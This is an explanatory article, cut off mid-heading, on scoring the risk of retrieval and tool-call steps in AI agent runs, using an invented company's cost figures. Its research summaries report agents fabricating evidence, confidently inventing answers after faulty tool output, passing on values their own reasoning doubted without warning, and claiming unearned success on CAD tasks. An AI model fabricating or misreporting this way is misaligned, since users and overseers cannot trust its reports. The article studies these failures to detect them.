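# Risk scoring across the steps of retrieval-augmented and tool-using AI agent runs

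## What is a risk score for an agent run, and what counts as a failure?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a request in steps. It searches for documents, calls tools such as a calculator or a database, and uses the results to decide what to do next, until it writes an answer. In retrieval-augmented generation, the model writes from retrieved documents as well as what it learned in training. A risk score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely something in this process is to be wrong. It can apply to one retrieved document, one tool output, one piece of reasoning, or the whole run, meaning everything the agent did on one request. Operators use the score to decide whether to accept an answer or intervene, for instance by searching again or asking a person.

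One reason to score more than the final answer is that errors often occur early. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In the median run, the error that caused the failure occurred 18% of the way through. A language model did the tracing, and because the sample includes only failed runs, it doesn't show how many early errors don't lead to failure.

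### The running example

Suppose a user asks by what percentage the operating costs of Harrow Foods, an invented company, rose from 2024 to 2025. The agent searches for the company's 10-K, the annual report that listed US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The search returns a page with figures of $412.0 million for 2024 and $463.5 million for 2025. The agent sends (463.5 − 412.0) / 412.0 to a calculator, which returns 0.125. It then writes a short paragraph reporting that costs rose 12.5%, according to the annual report.

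Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, a statistical method for deciding which runs to accept, write such a run as

$$\tau = (X, A_1, O_1, A_2, O_2, \ldots, A_T, O_T, Y)$$

Here $X$ is the request, $A_j$ is the agent's $j$-th action, $O_j$ is the resulting observation, $T$ is the number of steps and $Y$ is the final answer. A step is an action together with its observation. In the Harrow run, $T$ is 2. The search is $A_1$, the page from the report is $O_1$, the calculation is $A_2$, the number 0.125 is $O_2$, and the paragraph is $Y$. Opoku and Banahene also score the writing of the answer as if it were another step.

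Even a run this short can go wrong in several places. *FinSAgent* (2026), which describes a question-answering system for SEC filings, lists errors such as figures from the wrong fiscal period, wrong arithmetic on correct data, and invented numbers.

### Scores during the run, labels afterwards

Each step has a score and an audited label. The step score $S_j$ is available while the agent is running and predicts whether the step will be labeled a failure. A higher score means that the step looks less trustworthy. For the search, the score might be one minus the retriever's confidence. For the calculation, it might be an error flag or the output of a verifier, which is a second model or program that checks the first one's work. The audited label $F_j$ is assigned later, based on a person's judgment, a reference answer, an automatic validator or a trusted verifier. It is 1 if the step really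 failed and 0 if it did not, though some schemes allow values in between. Past runs that have both scores and labels can be used to set a threshold.

A step can have a low risk score even when its answer is wrong. In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) asked small open models to extract figures from SEC filings and to give the page and a word-for-word quote for each. Software then checked that the quote appeared on the page and contained the figure. One question concerned Bank of America's net change in derivatives over the first nine months of 2025. The model quoted the right line, which has four figures in it, but picked −2,874. The correct figure, 3,145, was in another column. The answer passed every check, so a step score built on those checks would have been close to 0, but the audited label is 1. Of 10,000 answers from ten models, 944 gave a wrong value for an answerable question and still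 passed, mostly because the model misread a unit or column.

Labels also contain errors. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) compared an automatic rule with a human reviewer on whether an agent had genuinely double-checked its work. The two agreed on 67 of 81 runs, but agents double-checked so rarely that much of this agreement could be due to chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two people who labelled a separate sample without seeing any other labels agreed with each other no better.

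Step labels also depend on the convention used to assign them. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of step-by-step labels for tool-using agents, labels a wrong step and every later step that depends on it as wrong, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves to an unrelated subtask. A search that finds nothing useful can get a neutral label, so necessary exploration does not count as error. Other researchers mark a single step as the source of the failure. Wang and colleagues marked the earliest fault that led to the failure, and in 37 of 88 runs it came before the step that earlier human annotators had marked as decisive. A step score that does well against one set of labels may therefore do worse against another, even when the agent and the score are unchanged.

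### Two definitions of failure

Studies also differ in what counts as failure for a whole run. Under the *final-answer definition*, a run fails if and only if its final answer is wrong. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition for agents that research hard questions on the web, and a language model decides whether each final answer is wrong by comparing it with a reference answer. Under the *whole-run definition*, a run also fails if any step was wrong or unsupported, even if the final answer is right. Opoku and Banahene use this definition. They set $V = 1$ for a wrong final answer and $U = 1$ for an upstream error (one made before the final answer), and a run fails when $U = 1$ or $V = 1$.

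Every run that fails under the final-answer definition also fails under the whole-run definition, but a run can fail under the whole-run definition and still give a correct answer. For example, the search for Harrow Foods might return last year's report, which has the 2024 figure but not the 2025 one. The agent fills the gap with 463.5 million, from a half-remembered news item or a guess. The calculator returns 0.125, and the agent's paragraph cites the annual report for a 12.5% rise. The answer is correct, but nothing the agent retrieved supports the 2025 figure.

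| What happens in the Harrow run | Final-answer definition | Whole-run definition |
|---|---|---|
| Right report, right figures, answer 12.5% | Passes | Passes |
| Last year's report, agent invents the 2025 figure and hits on the true one | Passes | Fails |
| Calculator returns 0.152, agent writes 12.5% anyway | Passes | Fails, if repaired errors count |
| Right report, agent reads the wrong column and gets the percentage wrong | Fails | Fails |

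Both of the middle rows have real examples. *SOAR* (2026), a paper on training search agents, documents a case where the agent Search-R1 failed to retrieve key evidence, made it up, and still reached the correct answer. Adeniji and colleagues deliberately corrupted some of their calculator's outputs. In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, but the model used 6, without commenting or recalculating, and got the problem right.

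The calculator case shows that the whole-run definition is ambiguous about errors the agent later corrects. Under Opoku and Banahene's formula, a run fails if any step fails, even if the agent recovers. *AgentProcessBench* gives credit to a step that identifies and corrects an earlier error. Researchers who count corrected errors as failures will report more failures than those who don't, and the difference will be largest for agents that are good at correcting their errors.

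An agent can recover from an error more often when it can redo the work itself. In a second experiment, Adeniji and colleagues had agents look up molecular energies, which a model cannot calculate without a tool. The agents used a wrong retrieved value in 681 of the 702 cases that could be judged from the record. When the first lookup was wrong, final accuracy fell to between 2% and 4%. On such tasks the two definitions are nearly equivalent, because an upstream error almost always carries through to the answer. They differ when an agent can compensate for the error or reaches the right answer by luck.

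A correct percentage is enough for a user who wants a rough idea of Harrow's costs. It is also enough for a benchmark designer with a list of reference answers, who can grade thousands of runs with little effort. An analyst who will put the number in a report under their own name needs to know where it came from, since someone may ask. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark on SEC filings, marks an answer incorrect if it contains any number without a clear source. Developers who train an agent on its own successful runs have another reason to check the evidence. As *SOAR* points out, rewarding a correct answer that rests on made-up evidence may teach the agent to retrieve badly.

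The stakes also depend on whether anyone reviews the output before it takes effect. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes assistants, whose work a person reviews, from unattended systems, where the agent's output is the final action. For example, an unattended agent that issues refunds can skip an identity check and still leave the correct balance in the database. If it skips the check for the next customer, it could refund an impostor.

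The definition of failure can greatly change an agent's measured success rate. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) regraded three 2025 models on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test with airline and retail tasks. They counted a success only if the agent had also followed policy, reported data faithfully and met four further requirements. Between 27% and 78% of the original successes, depending on the model and the domain, no longer counted. In retail, the regrading reversed the ranking of two models: Mistral-Large-3 fell from 68% to 16%, while Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from 61% to 27%. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three models under test, which is not ideal, but the researchers read all 131 airline cases themselves and upheld about 94% of the judge's verdicts. Their requirements are somewhat broader than the whole-run definition, since they include answering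 every question the customer asked.

The gap is sometimes smaller. In the *EgoLink* (2026) challenge, a contest for agents that work from first-person video, one entry scored 0.896 on results and 0.802 on correct use of tools. Many failures also happen at the very end of a run, where both definitions count them. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long chains of calls to business software and required both the right calls and the right answer. In 77% of the failing runs, excluding tasks that no model passed, the agent brought the software to the correct final state but then failed to deliver the answer correctly.

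### Ranking, calibration and exchangeability

Whichever definition applies, a good score should rank failed runs above successful ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. For example, suppose two runs failed, with scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and three succeeded, with scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The failed run has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one failure and one success, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For step scores, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) explains that an AUROC pooled across tasks and steps can look good merely because some tasks are easy or some steps come near the end of a run, and that comparing attempts at the same task, at the same step, removes both effects.

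Calibration concerns the size of the scores. Risk scores are calibrated if, among all runs with a score of 0.2, about 20% fail, and likewise for every other value. Dividing the five scores above by ten would leave their AUROC at 0.83, but the average predicted risk would drop from 40% to 4% while 40% of the runs still failed. The opposite defect is possible too. If a fifth of all runs fail, a score of 0.2 for every run is perfectly calibrated and cannot tell any run from any other, a point that Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, make with a constant predictor of this kind. The two properties do improve separately in practice. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found clearly better calibration in the recent ones, while on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, ranking had not noticeably improved.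 (Statisticians also speak of calibrating a threshold, which means choosing it from past runs. A score can be poorly calibrated in the sense used here and still support a sound threshold.)

Past runs can stand in for future ones if the runs are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would leave their statistics unchanged. Given 99 past runs and one new one, all exchangeable and with no tied scores, the new run has exactly a 1 in 100 chance of having the highest score, whatever the score measures. Guarantees about thresholds rest on this kind of counting argument. Opoku and Banahene assume exchangeability only between complete runs, so their argument holds even though one step in a run can affect the next, as when fetching the wrong report causes the wrong calculation. It no longer holds if the company changes its reporting format, or a new group of users asks harder questions, and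 the past runs contain nothing similar.

### Why length matters

Small risks add up over a long run. If each step succeeds independently with probability 0.99, a run of $T$ steps is free of error with probability $0.99^T$. That is about 90% for 10 steps, 61% for 50, just under 50% for 69 and 37% for 100. For a 100-step run to have a 90% chance of being error-free, each step would have to be about 99.9% reliable.

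Treating steps as independent is a simplification, and measured success rates fall both above and below what it predicts. Wan and colleagues found that chains of 20 subtasks passed 33 percentage points more often than the product of the separate pass rates predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports the opposite for Qwen3 30B, which succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks but only 22% of tasks about four times as long, where independence predicts 33%. Across all ten models in that study, however, the average success rate was 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on long ones, well above the roughly 34% that independence predicts from the short-task average. Averaging over unlike models blurs the comparison, but the result makes it hard to believe that success generally decays faster than independence predicts.

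*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed a constant risk of failure for each minute that a task would take a human, which would give every agent a half-life. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ord has since concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. The same paper argues that success rates across tasks of different lengths cannot show whether it does. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, produces a curve that looks like declining risk, because runs on the hard tasks fail early and drop out. Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish the two explanations.

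The formula also fits the whole-run definition of failure better than the final-answer definition, because it gives the chance that no step goes wrong, which is the strict whole-run standard for success. Under the final-answer definition, an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can do much better than $0.99^T$. At 100 steps, nearly two runs in three would contain an error, but how many of those end in a wrong answer depends on recovery, which the formula doesn't include.

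## How can retrieved documents be scored for risk?

In the Harrow run, the search is the first thing that can go wrong. Retrieval makes invented answers less common but doesn't eliminate them. *SoK* (2026), a review of agents that retrieve documents, cites tests in which legal research tools with retrieval gave false or unsupported answers up to 33% of the time.

The search might return an irrelevant document, such as the annual report of another company called Harrow, or an insufficient one, such as last year's report, which covers the right company and costs but has no 2025 figure. It might also return a stale document, which was once correct but no longer is. Suppose Harrow found an accounting error and restated its 2024 costs as $405.0 million. The original report would still show $412.0 million, and an agent relying on it would report a rise of 12.5% when the corrected figures give 14.4%.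 If the search returns both versions, the documents contradict each other.

Notes an agent saved during earlier runs have similar problems. Lin and colleagues point out that a note can go out of date while remaining relevant, and that an agent may save a guess and later retrieve it as a fact unless it stored its confidence with the note.

### How the scores work

The retriever's own similarity score takes the least computation. An embedding model turns the question and each chunk of text into lists of numbers, $q$ and $d$, and the retriever computes the cosine of the angle between them, $q \cdot d / (\lVert q \rVert \lVert d \rVert)$. One minus this value can serve as a risk score. However, similarity mostly reflects topic. A company's annual report from last year will score almost as high as this year's because the two use nearly the same words.

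A support verifier instead judges whether the passage backs up an answer. Many verifiers are entailment models, which are trained to decide whether one text implies another, contradicts it or has no bearing on it. Opoku and Banahene suggest scoring the retrieval step as one minus the source support. An operator can run a verifier right after the search to check whether the passage contains enough to answer the question. This could catch the missing 2025 figure before the agent guesses it. The operator can also run the verifier on the drafted answer. In the Harrow run, it should check the two dollar figures rather than "12.5%", which does not appear in the report.

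When a passage has many sentences, the verifier needs a rule for combining the results for each sentence. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tests a conservative rule, which marks a claim as contradicted if any sentence contradicts it, and a rule that averages over all the sentences relevant to the claim. The conservative rule seems better when documents may conflict, because an average can hide one dissenting sentence among many that agree. In the paper's tests, small entailment models matched or outperformed language models that rated each claim, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

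Another approach is to reword the query. The agent searches for terms such as "operating costs" and "operating expenses", and answers separately from each set of results. If four of five wordings lead to 12.5% and one leads to 14.4%, the disagreement is 0.2. Sampling several answers from the same documents takes less computation but reveals less. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026) describes "retrieval-state lock-in", where every sample rests on nearly the same evidence, so the answers agree even if that evidence is wrong. Rewording the query helps with this only if it changes what the retriever finds.

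Finally, the operator can have the model answer once with the passage and once without it, then compare the answers. If Harrow published its 2025 costs after the model's training ended, the passage should change the answer, so a difference isn't necessarily a bad sign. The comparison is more useful for facts the model probably learned in training.

| Fault in the Harrow search | Similarity | Support verifier | Reworded queries | Answer without the passage |
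|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another company's report (irrelevant) | Often low | No support | Often disagree | Little help |
| Last year's report (insufficient) | High | No support for a 2025 figure | May find the right report | Little help |
| Original 2024 figure, since restated (stale) | High | Full support | Disagree if one finds the new figure | Differs if the model learned the new figure |
| Both 2024 figures (contradictory) | High for both | Contradiction, if it reads both | Disagree if they favor different reports | May match one of them |

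Stale documents are the hardest to catch, because an outdated page fully supports the outdated answer. A planted document can go undetected for the same reason. The most direct way to catch a stale document is to check its date and look for a later version.

### Why the model's own confidence is a weak proxy

A simpler alternative to these checks is to measure how confident the model is in its answer. Some uncertainty measures use the probabilities that the model assigned to its words, while others calculate how much several sampled answers differ in meaning. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) tested seven such measures on two models, Llama2-chat 7B and Mistral-7B, with 3,000 questions from each of three datasets.

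Adding a document generally made the models look more certain, even when the researchers deliberately chose an irrelevant one. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, one measure of disagreement among Mistral's sampled answers averaged 0.48 with no document, 0.05 with an irrelevant document and 0.03 with a relevant one. An operator who saw only these numbers could hardly tell whether the retrieved document was relevant. For Llama2 on the same dataset, the fall in uncertainty seems to come from questions where the irrelevant document changed the answer. Where the answer stayed the same, the average of one standard measure barely changed, from 0.897 to 0.909.

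Soudani and colleagues also set out how a good uncertainty measure should behave. For example, uncertainty should rise if the model keeps its answer even though the passage contradicts it, but it usually fell. One measure they tested, semantic entropy, groups sampled answers by meaning and is high when they spread over many groups. With documents from BM25, a keyword-based retriever, Llama2's average semantic entropy in such cases dropped from 4.16 to 3.55. This experiment assumed that the passage was right, so it treated any wrong answer as contradicted. Comparing answers with the passages directly, using an entailment model, gave similar results.

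The researchers' remedy was to multiply the uncertainty $\mathcal{U}$ by a factor that depends mainly on support:

$$\mathcal{U}_{\text{cal}} = (1.20 - 0.05E - 0.05R_1 - 0.90R_2)\,\mathcal{U}$$

Here $E$ measures how well the answers with and without the passage agree, $R_1$ is the passage's support for the answer given without it, and $R_2$ is its support for the answer given with it. All three run from 0 to 1. When the two answers are the same, the factor is 0.20 if the passage fully supports the answer and 1.15 if it gives no support. When MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model, supplied the support scores, the AUROC of semantic entropy for Llama2 rose from 0.67 to 0.76 on Natural Questions, from 0.73 to 0.80 on TriviaQA and from 0.64 to 0.72 on PopQA.

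That is a substantial gain from one extra check, but the method assumes that the passages are true and don't contradict each other, so it can't help with an outdated report. The two models are also old, though the basic concern remains. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) argues that low perplexity, which means the model found its own wording predictable, is reassuring only when the retrieved passage covers the question. When coverage is poor, the model may answer from what it learned in training, and an unsupported answer can have equally low perplexity.

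### Missing knowledge and conflicting sources

An agent can't choose its next step from a single high risk score, because missing information and conflicting documents need different responses. If the 2025 figure is missing, the agent should search again. If two reports give different figures for 2024, another search may just find more copies of both, so the agent needs to compare the reports, for instance by checking which is later and whether it mentions a correction, or ask a person. Lin and colleagues distinguish missing knowledge from conflict, and they also separate conflicts among documents from conflicts between a document and what the model learned in training.

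Models don't reliably resolve conflicting evidence on their own. In work that Lin and colleagues review, models accepted coherent evidence that contradicted their learned knowledge, yet favored evidence that agreed with what they had learned. On biomedical questions, the order of conflicting documents could change the answer, so a confident answer may depend on which document came first.

Scoring each document separately before combining them can distinguish a lack of knowledge from a conflict between documents. If no document is sufficient to support an answer, the agent lacks knowledge. If several are sufficient but support different answers, the documents conflict. A verifier that reads all the documents as one text and returns a single number can lose this information.

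### A calibrated similarity cut-off

Retrievers usually return a fixed number of chunks, such as the top five, or every chunk above a hand-picked similarity threshold. *CONFLARE* (Rouzrokh, Faghani and colleagues, 2024) proposes using past questions to set the threshold instead. This is an early application to retrieval of conformal prediction, a family of techniques for setting thresholds with a known error rate.

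The operator first collects questions that the document database can answer. For each question, the operator checks the chunks from most to least similar until one contains the answer, and records that chunk's similarity to the question. A language model can both collect the questions and check the chunks. The operator then picks an acceptable error rate $\alpha$ and uses it to set a similarity cut-off. For every new question, the system retrieves all chunks above the cut-off.

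For example, suppose there are 19 calibration questions and the two lowest recorded similarities are 0.58 and 0.63. With $\alpha = 10\%$, the cut-off is the second-lowest value, 0.63. If the new question is exchangeable with the 19 others, the similarity of its answer-bearing chunk is equally likely to fall in any of 20 places in the ranking. Only two of those places are below 0.63, so the chance of missing the chunk is 2/20, or 10%. In general, the cut-off is the $k$-th lowest value, where $k$ is $\alpha(n+1)$ rounded down and $n$ is the number of calibration questions.

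The pseudocode from Rouzrokh and colleagues uses a plain percentile, without the $n+1$ correction. With the usual percentile interpolation, the cut-off would be about 0.654 and the chance of a miss would be between 10% and 15%. The effect of omitting the correction shrinks as the number of questions grows.

Now suppose the Harrow question brings up four chunks:

| Chunk | Similarity | Kept at $\alpha = 10\%$ (cut-off 0.63) | Kept at $\alpha = 5\%$ (cut-off 0.58) |
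|---|---|---|---|
| Cost table, 2025 report | 0.81 | Yes | Yes |
| Cost table, last year's report | 0.78 | Yes | Yes |
| Paragraph on fuel prices | 0.69 | Yes | Yes |
| Note on leases | 0.61 | No | Yes |

A stricter error rate lowers the cut-off and lets in more text. Rouzrokh and colleagues warn that the text may eventually exceed what the model can read at once or worsen its answers.

The guarantee is that at least one chunk in the set should contain the answer, not that every chunk is relevant. It covers only questions that the database can answer, because all the calibration questions are of that kind. If the 2025 report were not in the database, last year's table would still pass at 0.78. The model can still misread good evidence or use one side of a contradiction without mentioning the other. Rouzrokh and colleagues released software but reported no experiments, so *CONFLARE* is better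 read as a proposal than as a tested filter.

According to Lin and colleagues, later methods extend the guarantee to cover both retrieval and generation. Much of the recent testing concerns a related filter that removes claims from the finished answer rather than documents from the search results. The system splits an answer into claims, scores each one and deletes those below a threshold. In the version that Chen and colleagues tested, the researchers find the lowest threshold for each past question at which every surviving claim is true. They then set a common threshold. If the target is 90%, they set it high enough that at least 90% of filtered answers should contain no false claim.

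An empty answer contains no false claims, so a filter can meet its target by deleting everything. Chen and colleagues found that strict targets often led to empty or uninformative answers, and that the guarantee was not robust when the test questions differed from the calibration questions or when distracting material was present. They supplied enough reference text to answer each question, so they didn't test failed searches, and their results bear only indirectly on *CONFLARE*. Still, both methods rely on calibration data that resemble the data the system will handle in use.

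Scoring is harder when an agent chooses its own searches, because the evidence behind each answer depends on when the agent stopped searching. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) applied claim filtering to such agents, using GPT-6 Luna and Llama 3.1 8B on three question-answering datasets. Stricter targets consistently came with a larger share of fully supported answers, but also with fewer surviving claims and more empty answers. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which covers questions that need several linked searches, reports all three measures together. This is good practice because the share of supported answers means little without the other two.

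### Answering directly, retrieving or declining

Retrieval sometimes makes an answer worse. *Know Before You Fetch* (2026) measures this with a harm rate, the share of questions that a model answers correctly without retrieval but incorrectly with it. A system can try to avoid this by retrieving only when the model's unaided answer looks risky.

*BalanceRAG* (Jia, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses two risk thresholds. The system answers directly if the estimated risk of doing so is below the first threshold. Otherwise, it retrieves documents and answers if the new risk estimate is below the second. If both estimates are too high, it declines to answer.

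An operator has to choose the two thresholds together, because the first determines which questions reach the second. Suppose the operator wants at most 10% of answers to be wrong and tunes each branch separately. Of 1,000 questions, the system answers 600 directly and gets 60 wrong. Retrieval also had a 10% error rate when the operator tested it on all 1,000 questions, but now it receives only the 400 hard ones and gets 80 wrong. The total is 140 wrong answers, or 14%. Jia and colleagues avoid this by testing pairs of thresholds.

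When the target was for at most 15% of the answers given to be wrong, Qwen2.5-7B answered 64% of questions directly and 36% after retrieval, and 11.6% of its answers were wrong. When the researchers added a 20% limit on answers that use retrieval, the model still answered 99.9% of questions, and 13.0% of its answers were wrong. For the weaker Llama3.2-3B, the same limit cut the share of questions answered from 77% to 66%.

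These figures use the final-answer definition of failure. Under the whole-run definition, a correct direct answer could still count as a failure because it lacks a source, so a system might have to retrieve documents even when the model can already answer correctly.

Some systems use thresholds that a developer set by hand. The controller in *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (2026) answers when confidence is at least 0.7 and otherwise keeps searching until its budget runs out. It then declines if confidence is 0.3 or lower, and sends the question for review if confidence is between 0.3 and 0.7. The paper notes that 0.7 can be read as a probability only if the confidence is calibrated, and recommends choosing the threshold on separate validation data.

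Even with a good threshold, confidence-based routing may not gain much over constant retrieval. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (2026) compared the two policies on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Average F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, was 0.401 without retrieval, 0.467 with constant retrieval and 0.483 with routing. After correction for multiple tests, only three of 18 comparisons between routing and constant retrieval showed a clear difference, two in favor of routing and one against. The OpenAI model's threshold sent 98.5% of questions to retrieval, so the two policies were nearly identical for that model.

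*Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* (2026) suggests comparing the best possible mix of policies with the best single policy before building a router. On its task, where the answer is a span of text in a document, perfect routing would have beaten the best single policy by only 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points.

### Errors of retrieval and errors of generation

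When an answer is wrong, the operator needs to know whether to fix the search or the model's use of what it found. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) sorts errors by whether they arise in splitting documents into chunks, retrieving the chunks, reranking them or writing the answer. Writing errors include answering when the model should have declined. A language model classifies the writing errors using the question, the chunks, the wrong answer and the correct one. Because it needs the correct answer, the method can supply audited labels for past runs but can't score a new run in progress.

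*Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (2026) suggests that the main problem is often "evidence override", where the system retrieves relevant evidence but the model ignores it, rather than the search itself. It reports override rates of 28.4% on medical questions and 42.3% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining documents, compared with 7.0% and 5.8% for failures of the evidence itself. A score for the document alone would miss an override, so the operator would have to check the answer against the document. Forcing the model to follow its documents strictly led to worse results than no retrieval in 30% of cases, so it is not a safe fix.

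These rates probably depend heavily on the task. Override is more likely when the model already has its own answer, and the agents in Adeniji and colleagues' molecular-energy experiment did not have one.

Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust*, look for both kinds of error without needing to know the correct answer. Their system retrieves from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between entities. It answers once normally, once when prompted to assume that the first answer was wrong because the retrieved material was poor, and once when prompted to assume that it had misused good material. A final prompt merges equivalent answers and scores each distinct answer by its share of the three. If two answers are "Italian" and one is "French", "Italian" gets 0.67 and "French" gets 0.33.

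On two datasets of complex questions, the method consistently improved calibration, while accuracy stayed the same or rose. It is less useful for diagnosis because the final prompt assigns the same shares to all three conditions. The scores therefore show that an answer is unstable, but not which assumption made it unstable. An operator could compare the three answers to see which prompt caused the change, but that would be weak evidence because a model that is told it was wrong may abandon a correct answer.

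## How can tool calls and tool outputs be scored for risk?

After the search, the agent in the Harrow run sends an expression to a calculator and relies on the number it returns. This step can go wrong in four ways, each requiring different evidence and a different fix.

| Question | Example failure in the Harrow run | Useful signal |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent need a tool? | It does the division without the calculator and gets 12.9% | Confidence in the unaided answer |
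| Did it choose the right tool? | It looks for operating costs in a share-price service | The model's internal state, or a verifier |
| Were the arguments right? | It divides by the 2025 figure and gets 11.1% | A verifier that reads the request and the call together |
| Is the output true? | The calculator returns 0.152 | A second calculation |

Lin and colleagues argue that the decision to call a tool and the final answer need separate thresholds because mistakes in each have different consequences. A needless call wastes time and may bring in false information, while skipping a necessary call can lead to an invented answer.

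### Scoring the call

Whether an agent needs a tool depends mostly on how well it would do without one. As with retrieval, the agent can use a confidence threshold to decide, and Lin and colleagues describe an agent called UALA that does this for tool calls in general. An operator can label past calls as needed or needless by rerunning the requests without tools and checking which ones the model still gets right. Needless calls can lower accuracy. In *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), prompting the small model Qwen2.5-3B to use a code interpreter, with no extra training, cut its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 63.4% to 48.6%.

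Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, on a model's internal activations to detect when the model chooses the wrong tool. Lin and colleagues cite work by Healy and colleagues that does this before the call runs. The operator needs access to the model's internals, which commercial providers rarely give. Lin and colleagues also found no test of whether probes trained on single questions also work on agents.

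A simpler rule checks whether the agent used a required tool. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) tested two such rules on agents that extract values from datasheets. The rules caught every planted failure, but the test was easy because the researchers planted the failures by withholding the tools that the rules look for. An agent that uses the right tools on the wrong document passes both rules.

Wrong arguments are harder to catch because they can still produce a valid result. If the agent divides by 463.5 instead of 412.0, the expression is well formed and the calculator evaluates it correctly. To find the error, a verifier has to compare the expression with the request and the retrieved page.

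### Checking the output

The simplest signal about an output is an error flag, such as a timeout message. A schema check confirms that the output has the expected fields and types. Range and unit checks reject implausible values, such as negative operating costs or a figure a thousand times too large. All of these take little compute and are worth running, but they would miss a plausible wrong value, such as 0.152 instead of 0.125. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) gives the example of a data tool that returns a plausible amount for the wrong store.

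*Outcome Monitors* (2026) suggests that checks of this kind miss most faults that corrupt plausible text. Its detector compares each tool output with rules learned for that tool. On faults modeled on real production incidents, it caught 25 of the 30 that broke a rule about structured values, but only 6 of the 27 that corrupted plausible text. It also flagged 0.80% of 53,078 recorded responses from public tools, which is a manageable number of alarms, although nobody confirmed that each one was a real failure.

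Comparing several outputs can reveal errors that no single output shows. If a tool counts the orders that meet a condition and then the orders that don't, the two counts should add up to the total. SilentGuard, the system described in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), uses this check. In the Harrow run, the agent could reverse the calculation by multiplying 412.0 by 1.152, which gives 474.6, not the 463.5 in the report.

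Repeating the same call helps only if the fault is temporary, since a calculator with a bug will return the same wrong answer every time. Retries can also distort experiments. *When Tools Silently Lie* points out that if researchers corrupt only the first response, an ordinary retry may return clean data, even if the agent was never told to verify anything.

Checking a result with a different tool gives better evidence that it is correct. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested agents that designed parts with CAD software. In 22 of 156 cases, agents that worked in a single attempt claimed success on a part that looked valid but failed a requirement. The number fell to 5 when agents could measure the part before claiming success.

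### How often agents accept silent errors

Researchers call a wrong output a silent error if it looks normal and carries no warning. *Tools Fail* (2024) argued that most tool failures are silent. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes incomplete or ambiguous results if the tool doesn't disclose the limitation.

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) made the broadest measurement of how often false tool outputs reach an agent's final answer. They replaced the relevant part of a tool's output with a plausible falsehood. Across 14 models, the falsehood reached the final answer an average of 68.0% of the time with web search, 40.1% with a second model that summarized documents, and 35.5% with a code executor.

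Relying on a tool is reasonable when the agent has no other source, so the researchers also looked at questions that each model could usually answer correctly on its own. The models still adopted the false result in 56.4%, 26.8% and 33.5% of those cases. Stronger models did better, but GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each still adopted false search results about half the time, and in 33% to 40% of cases where they could answer correctly on their own.

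Even when search results gave a nonsensical answer, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, models repeated it 12.6% of the time. In some reasoning traces, an agent questions the output, states the correct value, and then gives the user the false one without a warning.

Agents recognize explicit errors much more often than plausible wrong values. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected faults into multi-step tasks for six models. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. The 58.8% figure overstates how well agents detect wrong values, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault. Some of those reports were legitimate, since the test environments produce errors of their own. Reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less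 often than their standard counterparts but changed their plans more often.

An agent that notices an error may still fail to recover from it. *RITE* (2026), which tests agents on e-commerce tasks, finds that agents often fail to suspect a wrong value. Agents that do suspect it may not fetch it again, and those that fetch it again may not apply the correction to the rest of the task. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that 6% to 26% of runs with faulty tools end in a confident, made-up answer. It traces these answers to when the agent first accepts the bad data, before any retry.

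All these studies inject the errors, so they measure how often agents accept a wrong output, not how often tools produce one. If 2% of search results were plausible but wrong and an agent adopted 68% of those, about 1.4% of its searches would mislead it. The measured consequences also depend on how failure is defined. In *Outcome Monitors*, corrupted values spread to later steps in roughly one in five of the episodes where the researchers could trace them, and about two thirds of those episodes still passed the task's completion test.

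### Warning the agent or withholding the value

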